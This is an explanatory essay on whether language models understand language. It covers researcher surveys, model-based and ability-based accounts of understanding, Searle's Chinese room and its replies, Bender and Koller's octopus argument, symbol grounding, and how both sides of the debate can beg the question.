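# Testing Whether Language Models Understand Without Assuming the Answer

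## What it means to ask whether a language model understands

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train it to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on language models, answer questions about law and medicine, write working software and explain jokes. Researchers disagree about whether the models understand any of it, partly because they disagree about the machines and partly because they disagree about what "understand" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) calls understanding a "protean concept", and two people who agree on everything a model does can still disagree about whether it understands.

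Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe how engineers build language models. Software first cuts text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. One common scheme cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic, which adjust each list based on the text before it. The numbers for "bat" may at first carry features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The last layer gives the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. In training, engineers run enormous amounts of text through the model, much of it from the internet, and an automatic procedure changes the model's adjustable numbers to raise the probability of the token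 that actually came next. To produce text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions and good responses, and after that on human raters' judgements about which outputs they prefer. Many recent models are also trained to write out long intermediate working before they answer. No engineer writes a definition of "bat" into the model at any stage, so any connection the model has to bats comes from its training.

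### A divided field

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) recount in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* that, until recently, AI researchers mostly agreed their systems did not understand data the way people do. Language models ended that agreement. One camp cites the models' strong performance on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, as evidence of understanding. The other holds that training on text can teach a model only the form of language, because the model has no experience of what the words refer to. For example, it can use the word "tickle" but has never felt a tickle. The philosopher John Searle made a related argument in 1980 with a story about a man who answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook.

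In May and June 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science concerned with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked whether some model trained only on text, with enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The published percentages cover only the 327 respondents who had written at least two recent papers for the field's main conferences and journals, although Mitchell and Krakauer attribute the split to all 480 people who completed the survey. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also have access to images or other data beyond text. Only 36% agreed that text-only tests could, even in principle, measure how far a model understands language,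 so at least some of these researchers seem to have thought that a model could understand language even if no written test could establish that it did.

A newer survey suggests less scepticism, though it is weaker evidence of a change than it looks. Between November 2024 and January 2025, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, collected complete answers from 303 researchers in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields. They asked which criteria for intelligence, from a list, current systems lacked. Only 36% ticked language understanding, which Højer and colleagues read as a shift since the even split of 2022. But the two surveys had different respondents, and the 2022 question was about models that might one day exist rather than systems then in use. Respondents who left a box unticked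 also weren't necessarily saying that current systems met that criterion, since 47% left "embodiment" unticked and probably few of them thought ChatGPT had a body. Only 29% of respondents were willing to call the systems intelligent.

Both teams let respondents use their own definition of understanding. Michael and colleagues explained that any definition they supplied would risk begging the question, which means arguing from a premise that only someone who already accepts the conclusion would accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of arguing that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder. Everyone agrees that murder is wrong, so the conclusion follows if capital punishment is murder. But the argument gives opponents no reason to change their minds, because they think capital punishment is justified killing and not murder. Someone who starts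 from the premise that understanding just is giving good answers, or that only a living brain can understand, begs the question in the same way against people who disagree about whether machines understand.

### A system, a target and an account

Unlike an opinion poll, a test of understanding needs the word defined, because its designer has to know what would count as passing. In *Machine understanding*, a review by researchers from philosophy, psychology and computer science, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) offer a way to make the question precise without taking a side in advance. They treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, so that every claim has the form "S understands T". They ask anyone who makes such a claim to specify the system, the target and the account of understanding they have in mind.

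Specifying S takes some care. "Do language models understand language?" covers a whole class of designs, including models nobody has built yet, while a question about GPT-4 concerns one trained model with fixed weights. The same model with a search engine attached is a different system and may do things the bare model cannot. So is the pair made up of a model and a person who coaches it through a problem step by step. A commercial product that looks like one model may also pass each query to one of several. As for T, "language" could mean the meanings of words or the grammar of English, and a system might understand the grammar well but the meanings poorly. The meaning of "understand" may also change with T, since understanding a programming language is plausibly a different sort of thing from understanding a person.

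Chen and colleagues then sort accounts of understanding into two core families. On model-based accounts, understanding consists of having internal representations or procedures that correspond to the way the target works. Freeborn (2026) defends such an account in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. He holds that a system understands a property of a target when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, stable principles link that model to the target, and the model and principles together support reliable prediction. The last condition answers a standard worry about model-based accounts, that a system might contain the right structure without using it. If neuroscientists found Newton's law of gravitation encoded in the brain of a student who kept misapplying it, few teachers would say that the student understood it.

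On ability-based accounts, understanding consists in what a system can do, such as making predictions, solving problems or saying what would have happened if things had been different, regardless of how it does them. These accounts are difficult to apply because an examiner can observe only a finite number of performances, not the ability itself. Those performances can overstate the ability of a system that has practised on similar questions, or understate the ability of one that would have done better under other conditions.

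Either family can include two further requirements. The first is that the internal model or the ability must have the right causal history, meaning that it came from the right sort of contact with the target. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex over many conversations. It has never met a second Alex, who is so similar that talking with her would have left the system in exactly the same state. Anyone inclined to say that the system understands the first patient but not the second is relying on history, because nothing else separates the two cases. The second requirement is experience. When a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter, "You don't know what love is," she means that the girl has not yet felt it, even though she knows the word.

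### Two ways to predict a fall

The accounts come apart in an example that Chen and colleagues build from two very simple systems. Each takes a number of seconds as its input and returns the distance an object falls in that time. The one they call LOOK-UP is a lookup table, a store of ready-made answers with no further processing. Its entries are measured falls: so far in one second, so far in two. The other, EQUATION, has no stored measurements and computes the distance from Newtonian physics,

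d = ½ × g × t²

where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds it returns 19.6 metres and for four seconds 78.4, four times as far for twice the time. The formula ignores the resistance of the air, so real objects often fall short of it. LOOK-UP's measurements already have the air in them. On one particular test LOOK-UP gives the right distance for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%.

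Two imaginary scientists study these results. Dr Benchmark concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects because it got more answers right. Dr Decode concludes that EQUATION does, because its inner workings capture how distance depends on time, which is part of why objects fall as far as they do and is at best implicit in a list of measurements. Both scientists know the scores and have read the two programs. They agree on every fact, so running the same test again would not change either scientist's mind.

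Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode disagree about how the score relates to understanding. Dr Benchmark thinks getting the answers right is constitutive of understanding, meaning that it is at least part of what understanding is, as having three sides is part of being a triangle. Dr Decode thinks it is only evidential. It makes understanding more likely, as a high temperature makes an infection more likely, but it can mislead. Someone who knows that a patient has just left a sauna will stop relying on the thermometer, and Dr Decode similarly stops relying on the 83% because of how LOOK-UP works.

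Someone can hold an ability-based account without siding with Dr Benchmark. Suppose an examiner asks for the fall after 2.7 seconds and the table has no entry for 2.7. EQUATION returns about 35.7 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing. If the ability that matters is the ability to handle new cases, then EQUATION understands and LOOK-UP does not. The original score is evidence on this account too, but of a wider ability instead of an inner structure. Chen and colleagues observe that AI researchers mostly use benchmarks this way. A researcher who reports that a model can reason, based on a few hundred puzzles, means that its ability extends beyond those puzzles. How far it extends is a matter of judgement. EQUATION's success might show a grasp of falling objects in general, or only of medium-sized objects falling where there is no air.

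The extra requirements are less decisive in this case. If LOOK-UP's entries come from real measurements, it has a direct causal link to real falls. That might support saying it understands something narrow, such as how far things drop in ordinary air on Earth, but probably not gravity. Requiring experience does not separate the two systems, since presumably neither feels anything.

Examiners treat a law graduate's passing score on the bar exam as good evidence of legal understanding, because people who can answer the questions usually also have the related knowledge and broader skill. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4 has scored within the top 10% on a bar exam. Whether its score is equally good evidence depends on whether language models that can answer the questions also usually have that knowledge and skill, which the score alone cannot establish.

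### Degrees, and the dispute about consciousness

In ordinary use, understanding comes in degrees, though the example has so far treated it as something a system has or lacks. The accounts differ on what makes understanding deeper. On a model-based account, a physicist whose model of the planets includes Newton's laws understands their motion more deeply than one who has only Kepler's laws, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. On an ability-based account, deeper understanding is better performance over a wider range of cases. *Explicating objectual understanding* makes the degree depend on how well an agent can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts and how well justified the agent's commitment to it is, with a threshold above which people say outright that someone understands.

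Some of the disagreement over language models is probably about where that threshold lies. The phrase "in some non-trivial sense" in the 2022 survey sets it low, and half of those who took a side still said no. Freeborn gives a graded answer. He argues that present-day deep learning systems often do understand their targets but generally fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding, because what they have learned is only weakly unified and does not correspond to the target symbol by symbol. He calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis.

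Consciousness is harder to handle in this way. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires it. Many say that to understand something one must "grasp" it. In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, Bourget contrasts two explanations of that metaphor. An inferential theory explains grasping by the part a thought plays in a person's reasoning, while a phenomenal theory explains it by conscious experience. Chen and colleagues give an example of why people are drawn to the phenomenal theory. A reader may know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and still learn something, or seem to, from seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn.

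In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) imagine a chatbot, Z, that excels on every test anyone will ever devise but seems to have no experiences, and they ask whether it understands. People who say yes hold what Goldstein and Stanovsky call a functional definition, under which a system understands a task if it performs the task at least as well as a human expert. People who say no also require the system to be conscious. Goldstein and Stanovsky think this disagreement lies behind the whole debate about whether language models understand.

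This probably claims too much for consciousness. Dr Decode's complaint about LOOK-UP concerns how it produces its answers, not feelings. Goldstein and Stanovsky reply to this kind of objection that Z could not be a memorised table, since a finite machine cannot store answers to the unlimited number of sentences a language allows. That holds for Z, which by stipulation passes every possible test. Real models have passed only a finite number, so how they produce their answers remains an open question, whatever one thinks about experience. The functional definition is also demanding. A tourist who can order dinner in Chinese understands some Chinese without being an expert.

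If understanding is defined as requiring consciousness in addition to the functional condition, no test score is enough to show that a model understands. But a model that fails at the task doesn't understand under this definition or the purely functional one.

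## The objection that language models only manipulate symbols

In the late 1970s some AI researchers claimed that their programs understood English. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote a program that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers will say that he didn't eat it, although the story never mentions this. Schank's program could give the same answer because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

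In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) tried to show that a program that answers questions about stories understands nothing, however good its answers are. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first, and then a third batch, with rules for handing certain characters back. The rules identify characters only by their shape. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he hands back answers, but they don't tell him this.

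In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories. Someone who saw only the answers would think he understood both languages, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program. Searle concludes that the computer doesn't understand the Chinese stories either, since it has nothing that he lacks.

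The English stories work like the control in an experiment. The same man gives equally good answers in both languages, so the quality of the answers can't explain the difference in understanding. Searle was partly attacking the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, under which a machine counts as intelligent if it can pass for a person in written conversation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes several earlier stories similar to Searle's. Leibniz imagined walking around inside a thinking machine the size of a mill and finding only parts that push one another. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. In Searle's version, one man carries out the whole program, so nobody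 can object that he saw only a small part of the work.

### The argument without the story

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, restated the argument as premises and a conclusion. In slightly simpler words:

1. Programs are formal. They consist of rules for changing symbols according to their form, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things, such as an election or a hamburger.
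3. Form by itself is not content, and is not enough to produce it.

So running a program is not by itself having a mind, and is not enough to produce one.

Searle calls form "syntax" and content "semantics". Under a typical rule in Turing's early theory of computers, the machine prints a 0 and moves one square to the left. A programmer may use the 0 to stand for a vote or a debt, but the machine takes the same step either way.

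The room is meant to support premise 3, since the man has all of the form but none of the content. Searle adds that the man might get bored and treat the characters as moves in a chess game, while a woman looking through the window takes them for stock market predictions. Nothing in the shuffling makes one reading correct. When the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that Searle was begging the question, he answered that he took the premise to be a logical truth. The chess example is more convincing for a handful of characters than for a long conversation, because to turn pages of Chinese answers into legal chess moves, let alone good ones, the man would need a codebook that supplied most of the chess itself.

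Searle is attacking what he calls strong AI, the claim that anything running the right program must have a mind, even if it is built from beer cans and windmills. He rejects the broader claim that computers can't think. Brains are machines, he says, and some other machine might think too if it had the same power to cause thoughts.

If Searle is right, running GPT-4's program is not enough for understanding. But GPT-4 was also trained on what people wrote about the world, and it exchanges messages with people who live in it. Premise 3 is about form by itself, so it leaves open whether the training or the exchanges add content. Searle did think that programmed computers understand "exactly nothing", the same as a car or an adding machine. A critic who concludes the same about a language model has to argue that nothing besides the program contributes to understanding.

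### Four replies to the room

Researchers at Berkeley replied to Searle that the man is only one part of a system, which also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese characters, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered this "systems reply" by imagining that the man memorises the rules and the characters and does every calculation in his head, without the room. The whole system would then be inside him, Searle argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

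In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, Copeland finds a logical gap in both versions of Searle's argument. In the original, Searle concludes that the whole system doesn't understand Chinese because the man doesn't. This is like concluding that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because its cleaner hasn't. In the memorised version, the system is part of the man, so Searle must instead assume that if a person can't do something, no part of that person can do it. As a counterexample, Copeland imagines researchers who imprint a program for proving theorems on a small area of a man's brain, wired to a keyboard and screen. That part of his brain can then prove formulas that mean nothing to him.

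Copeland's objection seems right, so the Chinese room doesn't prove that the system lacks understanding, even if the man inside is sincere when he says he doesn't understand Chinese. It doesn't follow that the system understands, and Copeland himself thinks that Schank's program did not. Searle also warned that anyone who credits the system with understanding will have to credit stomachs with it, because a stomach also processes inputs into outputs. This argument is weak, since nobody has found a way to read a stomach's output as answers to questions about a story.

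Searle has a better point that doesn't depend on whether the man himself understands Chinese. The part of the man that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only which symbols follow which. A supporter of the systems reply can answer that the Chinese part also produces correct statements about what hamburgers contain and what happens when they burn. But it still seems to lack any connection to hamburgers themselves.

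Researchers at Yale proposed adding the connection by putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could do something like seeing, walking and hammering nails. Searle first answered this "robot reply" by pointing out that anyone who thinks the robot is necessary has given up the claim that the program is enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes.

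Searle wins the argument about strong AI here, because his opponents have changed their thesis. But he has not refuted their new thesis, that symbols with the right causal links to the world have content. The man doesn't know what the camera is pointing at, but this is no more decisive than his ignorance of Chinese was. A single cell in a person's visual system presumably doesn't know what the person is looking at either.

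The "brain simulator reply", which came from Berkeley and MIT, describes a program that reproduces every nerve cell firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker reading a story. If the machine doesn't understand the story, it is hard to see how the speaker does. Searle replaced the computer with a man turning valves on a huge set of water pipes, whose connections match those in the speaker's brain. Chinese answers come out at the end, yet neither the man nor the pipes understand them. He argued that, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, a simulated brain copies the order of the firings without the brain's power to cause thoughts.

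A simulated storm isn't wet, but a simulated pocket calculator gives real sums. Neither side gains much from this exchange because they disagree about whether understanding is more like the storm or the calculator. The water-pipe example also relies on the intuition that something so unlike a person couldn't understand, which may not be reliable. The philosopher David Cole reversed this intuition by imagining that each of his own nerve cells was conscious. The cells would find it absurd that squirting chemicals at one another could produce someone who understood English.

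Of the replies to Searle, the "other minds reply" matters most for testing. People judge whether others understand Chinese only by how they behave, so if a computer behaves as well, consistency seems to require the same judgement. Searle answered that he was asking what understanding is, not how anyone detects it. This is a fair answer, but examiners still need a way to detect understanding.

Searle considers a robot with a simulated brain whose behaviour nobody can distinguish from a person's. He agrees that it would be rational, even irresistible, to suppose that the robot had a mind, until someone learned that a formal program was producing the behaviour. He therefore treats behaviour as evidence of understanding, but thinks that knowledge of the mechanism can cancel that evidence. Everyone already knows that a program produces a language model's behaviour, and whether this cancels the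 evidence depends on premise 3.

### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, a paper on natural language understanding, shifted the objection from running a program to learning from text. They define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people use language to get across. M contains the pair (e, i) whenever people can use e to convey i. Understanding e means working out i from it. The intent behind "Open the window!" involves an actual window. A system that learns by predicting text encounters only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn M.

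They illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus called O taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day he gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

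Bender and Koller allow that O might manage small talk, because it only has to be coherent. But if someone showed him a row of objects, he could not pick out the coconut, since he has never observed what the word refers to. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, he could not build one even if he could build things under water. He can reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that in response to similar messages, and A may be satisfied. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O has no useful advice to give, and A would realise that something was wrong if she survived long enough to notice.

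Searle grants that the man in the room gives perfect answers but says he still lacks understanding, so no conversation could count against Searle's claim. Bender and Koller, however, predict that their octopus, O, will eventually make mistakes in its language that a sufficiently sensitive test would catch, so evidence could count against part of their argument.

Bender and Koller offered some evidence of their own from GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. They gave it A's plea about the bear, attributed to a man called Robinson, and its output included, among other things, advice to strap the sticks to his chest and to go and get his gun. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They argued that no model trained only to predict text could do this sum.

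The claim about arithmetic was wrong. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, got every two-digit addition in their test right after seeing worked examples. Current chatbots also give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller could reply that chatbots are not pure language models, because human raters helped train them, and that the internet contains plenty of advice about bears, whereas O had read only messages between two islanders. Both replies are fair, but Bender and Koller also considered the objection that a model might learn from much more text, and answered that the amount made no difference. They argued that people keep having new things to say, so a system without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This overlooks the possibility that a system could learn general rules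 and apply them to new messages, as people do with sums they haven't seen before.

No amount of text will let O pick out a coconut by sight, but this is a poor test of a model that can't see. A blind person can't choose the right photograph either, and nobody concludes that she doesn't know what a coconut is. Critics would say that she has handled coconuts, or at least other things with shells. On that view, the failure matters because of what it indicates about the learner's past, which an examiner who only reads answers can't observe.

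Bender and Koller make a similar argument about the programming language Java. They imagine a model that learns from all the Java code on GitHub but never sees a program run. This model should fail when asked for a program's output, because code alone doesn't include what the code does. Colleagues pointed out that GitHub is full of unit tests, short pieces of code that state which output a given input should produce. Bender and Koller accepted that a model could learn some of Java's meaning from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, but they counted this as partial grounding rather than pure form. Ordinary text is full of similar material, such as exam questions with answers and error messages that programmers paste beneath the faulty code, so by this standard much of the text language models are trained on is probably not pure form.

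Their evidence from children is less persuasive than it first appears. They cite a report that Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and experiments in which English-learning babies picked up Mandarin speech sounds from a person but not from television or radio. Children seem to need someone who pays attention to the same thing they do. But television has pictures as well as words, so if these results carried over to machines, they would also count against models that learn from video. The results show how children learn language and leave open whether something else could learn it in another way.

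The following year, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the objection its best-known name. Most of the paper is about the problems with building ever larger models, including the energy they use and the prejudices in their training text. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. A stochastic parrot stitches together sequences of words from its training text according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". Readers find meaning in the result, as A did in the octopus's compliments.

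The objection makes two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that models produce text by stitching fragments together. Studies of models' inner workings can show that this is mistaken or incomplete. The second is that meaning plays no part, and it rests on Bender and Koller's octopus argument. Even if a model used general rules instead of stitching, Bender and Koller would still say that it had learned rules about form.

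### What connects words to things

The octopus example has an older puzzle behind it. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Stevan Harnad (1990) imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each string of characters leads only to more strings, so the learner never reaches a meaning. A person who already speaks another language might break the code as cryptographers do, by guessing what Chinese speakers are likely to write about. Someone with no first language would have nothing to start from. Grounding is whatever connects at least some of the symbols to the things they are about.

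Harnad's solution was to ground a basic set of words in the ability to recognise things by the senses and sort them into categories. The other words could then be learned through language. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a sentence that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and will probably recognise the first zebra they see. A dictionary is useful to people because they already have some grounded words. A text-only language model seems to have the equivalent of an enormous dictionary but no grounded words.

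In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill question whether words need this connection at all. They draw on the theory that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. On this view, having the concept of an uncle largely means being able to connect it correctly with brothers, parents and nieces. Many words, such as "justice" and "unicorn", have no object that anyone could point to. Piantadosi and Hill argue that language models probably capture important parts of meaning in this way, and that we can't tell whether a model does just from knowing that it learned from text, so we have to study how its internal states relate to one another.

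This answer works better for some words than for others. Someone who knows how "prime number" relates to division and the other numbers plausibly knows everything about what it means. Many people will feel that relations leave out the main part of what "red" or "sour" means. Critics also object that a web of relations may fit more than one set of objects, much as Searle's characters might represent either Chinese or a chess game. A larger and more detailed web will fit fewer sets of objects, but relations alone may never narrow them to one.

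Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, start from a different theory of meaning. Philosophers such as Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke argued that what a speaker's word refers to depends partly on the speaker's community and on the word's history. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he got it from a community in which some people could tell the difference. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the text in a model's training data also has such a history, since people wrote it about real things. That may be enough for the model's words to refer to those things, even if the model perceives nothing.

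If they are right, the octopus's "coconut" refers to coconuts, which removes one reason for calling a model's output meaningless. But this does little to show that the model understands. A schoolboy who has heard the word "quark" once can use it to ask what a quark is, and his word refers to quarks although he understands almost nothing about them. Emma Borg (2025) makes a similar distinction in *LLMs, Turing Tests and Chinese Rooms*. She argues that models' output has real meaning because it belongs to an existing human practice, but suggests it may make no sense to speak of the models as understanding it.

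Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, goes further and attributes the meaning in a conversation with a model entirely to the human. People decide whether a model's statement is correct, and people answer for the consequences of relying on it. The model can't commit itself to a claim as a witness does, because nobody can hold it to account. Fenoglio holds that more capable models would not change this, and acknowledges that no behavioural evidence could meet his criterion. His account may well be right about responsibility, but it is less convincing about understanding, because a person who never had to answer for anything could still understand a recipe.

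Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023) observe in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, rather than the discrete symbols Harnad had in mind. The grounding problem also arises for vectors, since a list of numbers is no more obviously about coconuts than a Chinese character is. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding, including links to perception and action, and agreement between speakers in a conversation. The relevant one here is what they call referential grounding, in which an internal state is about something in the world.

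Coelho Mollo and Millière's answer relies on a theory that explains what a state is about by its function. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood kept earlier hearts in existence. Similarly, a model's internal state could have the function of tracking some fact about the world if training preserved the state because it tracked that fact. They think this can happen when developers train a model on human preferences, since raters may reward answers for being true. They think learning to predict text may also have this effect in limited areas. The argument about raters depends on what the raters reward. If they prefer confident and flattering answers, training will preserve states that track the raters' tastes, which are facts about the world but not the facts the answers are about.

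Harnad is still not persuaded that language models understand. In *Language Writ Large* (2024) he admits that ChatGPT's abilities surprised him and that nobody can fully explain them. But he holds that its words are grounded indirectly, through the people who connected words to things with their senses and then wrote the text. He suggests that a very large amount of text may reflect enough of the world's structure to make the model's lack of a direct connection hard to notice. Harnad and his opponents therefore agree about much of what the models have, but disagree about whether a system that relies on people's contact with the world can count as grounded itself. Most human knowledge of Antarctica or the Roman Empire is second-hand too, but it rests on words that people learned first-hand, which Harnad thinks is the difference.

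### Cameras and tools

Many current models learn from images as well as text, and many can search the web, run code or operate a computer. Bender and Koller imagined a model that learns from English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing linking the two. They thought it could not say how many dogs in a photograph are jumping, or point to the part of a photograph that a speaker had called cute. Models that have learned from photographs paired with text can now attempt both tasks, and often succeed. This doesn't contradict Bender and Koller, who wrote that a system might learn meaning from text combined with data about the world, to the extent that the data reflects what people intend. Their argument was about what is missing from the training data, so it weakens as developers add the missing data.

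Running code has the same effect on the Java example. A model that writes and runs a program also receives its output, which shows what the program does. If developers reward the model during training when its programs work, the results shape its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. If the model can run code only after training, each result affects the rest of that conversation but doesn't change the weights.

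Giving a language model a camera does not affect Searle's argument, because his answer to the robot reply already covers that case. Software converts a photograph into numbers before the model processes it, and the man in the room could receive those numbers on slips of paper without knowing that they came from a camera. Whether people accept or reject Searle's answer for the robot, they will judge it the same way for a model with a camera.

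It is harder to say whether a model that can find the coconut in a photograph would satisfy Harnad. It has part of the ability he asks for, but he wrote in 1990 that the only workable route ran "from the ground up", starting with the senses and arriving at symbols. Developers often work in the opposite direction, training a model on text first and adding images later. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A system could learn that certain patterns of pixels go with certain captions and still have no state whose function is to track dogs.

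Adding images and tools also doesn't answer the objection for text-only models. A model with a camera is a different system, so finding the coconut doesn't show whether the text-only version knew what the word meant. And a camera wouldn't satisfy people who think that understanding "tickle" requires having felt a tickle.

### Whether the room depends on its rulebook

Language models work very differently from the programs Searle was writing about. In *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* (2026), Kim argues that this difference weakens the Chinese room, because much of its force comes from picturing a man leafing through a rulebook. Some thought experiments still work when the technology changes. Choosing between one life and five is equally hard whether a runaway trolley or a self-driving car forces the choice. Kim thinks the Chinese room is more vulnerable to such changes because the feeling that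 "there is no understanding here" depends on how the imagined system works.

Kim identifies two assumptions in the picture. The first is that somebody wrote the rules in advance and that the symbols are isolated, so "mountain" and "river" are related only where a rule relates them. The second is that the system has no access to what it is doing, so the man can't tell whether he is answering a question about feelings or about geography. Kim argues that language models depart from both assumptions. He cites evidence that training gives related words related internal states, and that models can sometimes report changes researchers make to those states. He doesn't claim this proves understanding, and he accepts that the formal argument may survive.

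Kim is probably right that people find it easy to say a man with a rulebook doesn't know Chinese, but might hesitate to say the same of a system whose internal states for "mountain" and "river" reflect how mountains and rivers are related. But his description of the rulebook is unfair to Searle. Searle allowed the man "any formal program you like", and the program he started from had information about restaurants built into it. A rulebook good enough to answer any question about a story as a native speaker would must contain many relations between words. Kim also overstates how much a language model differs from the rulebook in revising its rules, since the model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it.

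A defender of Searle can also say that learned weights are still formal operations. To produce a token, a language model multiplies and adds numbers according to fixed rules, and a man could do the same with pencil and paper. For a model with seven billion weights, he would need roughly fourteen billion steps of arithmetic per token. At one step a second, each token would take him about 440 years, and he would not learn any Chinese from the work. He could also carry out the training by hand, since it too consists of rules for adjusting numbers. Premise 1 does not require that a person wrote the rules or that they fit in a book.

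Searle extended his argument to neural networks in 1990, when the Churchlands suggested that networks modelled on the brain might escape it. He imagined a "Chinese gym" full of men who speak only English, each doing the job of one unit in the network. No one in the gym understands Chinese, and he concluded that the gym as a whole can't learn what the words mean. He added that a single man working step by step can compute anything that many units compute together.

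Copeland objects that Searle again reasons from the parts to the whole, this time from hundreds of people to the group they form. He also objects that the gym only simulates a network. Even if the gym understands nothing, the network might, just as a real storm is wet although a simulated one isn't. This second objection is weaker for today's language models than for the networks Copeland had in mind. Language models run as arithmetic on digital chips, so there is usually no physical network to simulate, and the man with the pencil does the same job as the chip. The first objection is no weaker, because we still can't infer from the man's ignorance of Chinese whether the system he is running understands it.

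So learning doesn't make a language model any less formal, and Kim's argument doesn't refute any of Searle's three premises. Learning might still help with the words "by itself" in premise 3. A programmer could in principle type in the same billions of numbers by chance, and the resulting program would give the same answers. But a trained model has those numbers because people saw mountains and rivers and wrote about them. If Mandelkern and Linzen or Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, that history gives the model's words or internal states a connection to the world that the program by itself doesn't have. Searle would presumably reply that the man in the room could work with the same numbers and still not know what a mountain was.

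## How both sides can assume the answer, and what a fair test requires

People who deny that language models understand often give the reason that the models only predict words. As an argument, this needs a second premise:

1. The model only predicts words.
2. Nothing that only predicts words understands.

So the model doesn't understand.

People who take the opposite view often point to the quality of the answers. Their argument needs a second premise as well:

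1. The model answers like someone who understands.
2. Anything that answers like someone who understands does understand.

So the model understands.

In both arguments the conclusion follows from the premises, but each argument begs the question because its second premise is a more general form of its conclusion. Anyone who doubts the conclusion will also doubt that premise.

Past experience gives some support to both sides' second premises. Trott's *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?* describes some early word predictors, including one that just counts how common each word is and one that guesses each word from the word before it. Such programs struggled with basic grammar, and presumably nobody credited them with understanding. On the other side, until recently only people could discuss a contract sensibly, and people who can do that usually understand the contract.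 A language model predicts words and can also discuss a contract sensibly, so the two premises lead to opposite conclusions about whether it understands.

When people say a model "only" predicts words, they are describing the task engineers train it to do, but we can know the task and still know little about how the model does it. EQUATION, the program that computes how far an object falls, only multiplies numbers, yet Dr Decode thought it understood falling objects better than LOOK-UP did.

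### Two camps

Trott calls one camp "axiomatic rejection". Its members hold that language models can't understand because they lack something understanding requires. His examples are Searle's argument and Bender and Koller's. The other camp applies the "duck test", reasoning that a model that behaves as though it understands probably does, just as something that looks, swims and quacks like a duck is probably a duck.

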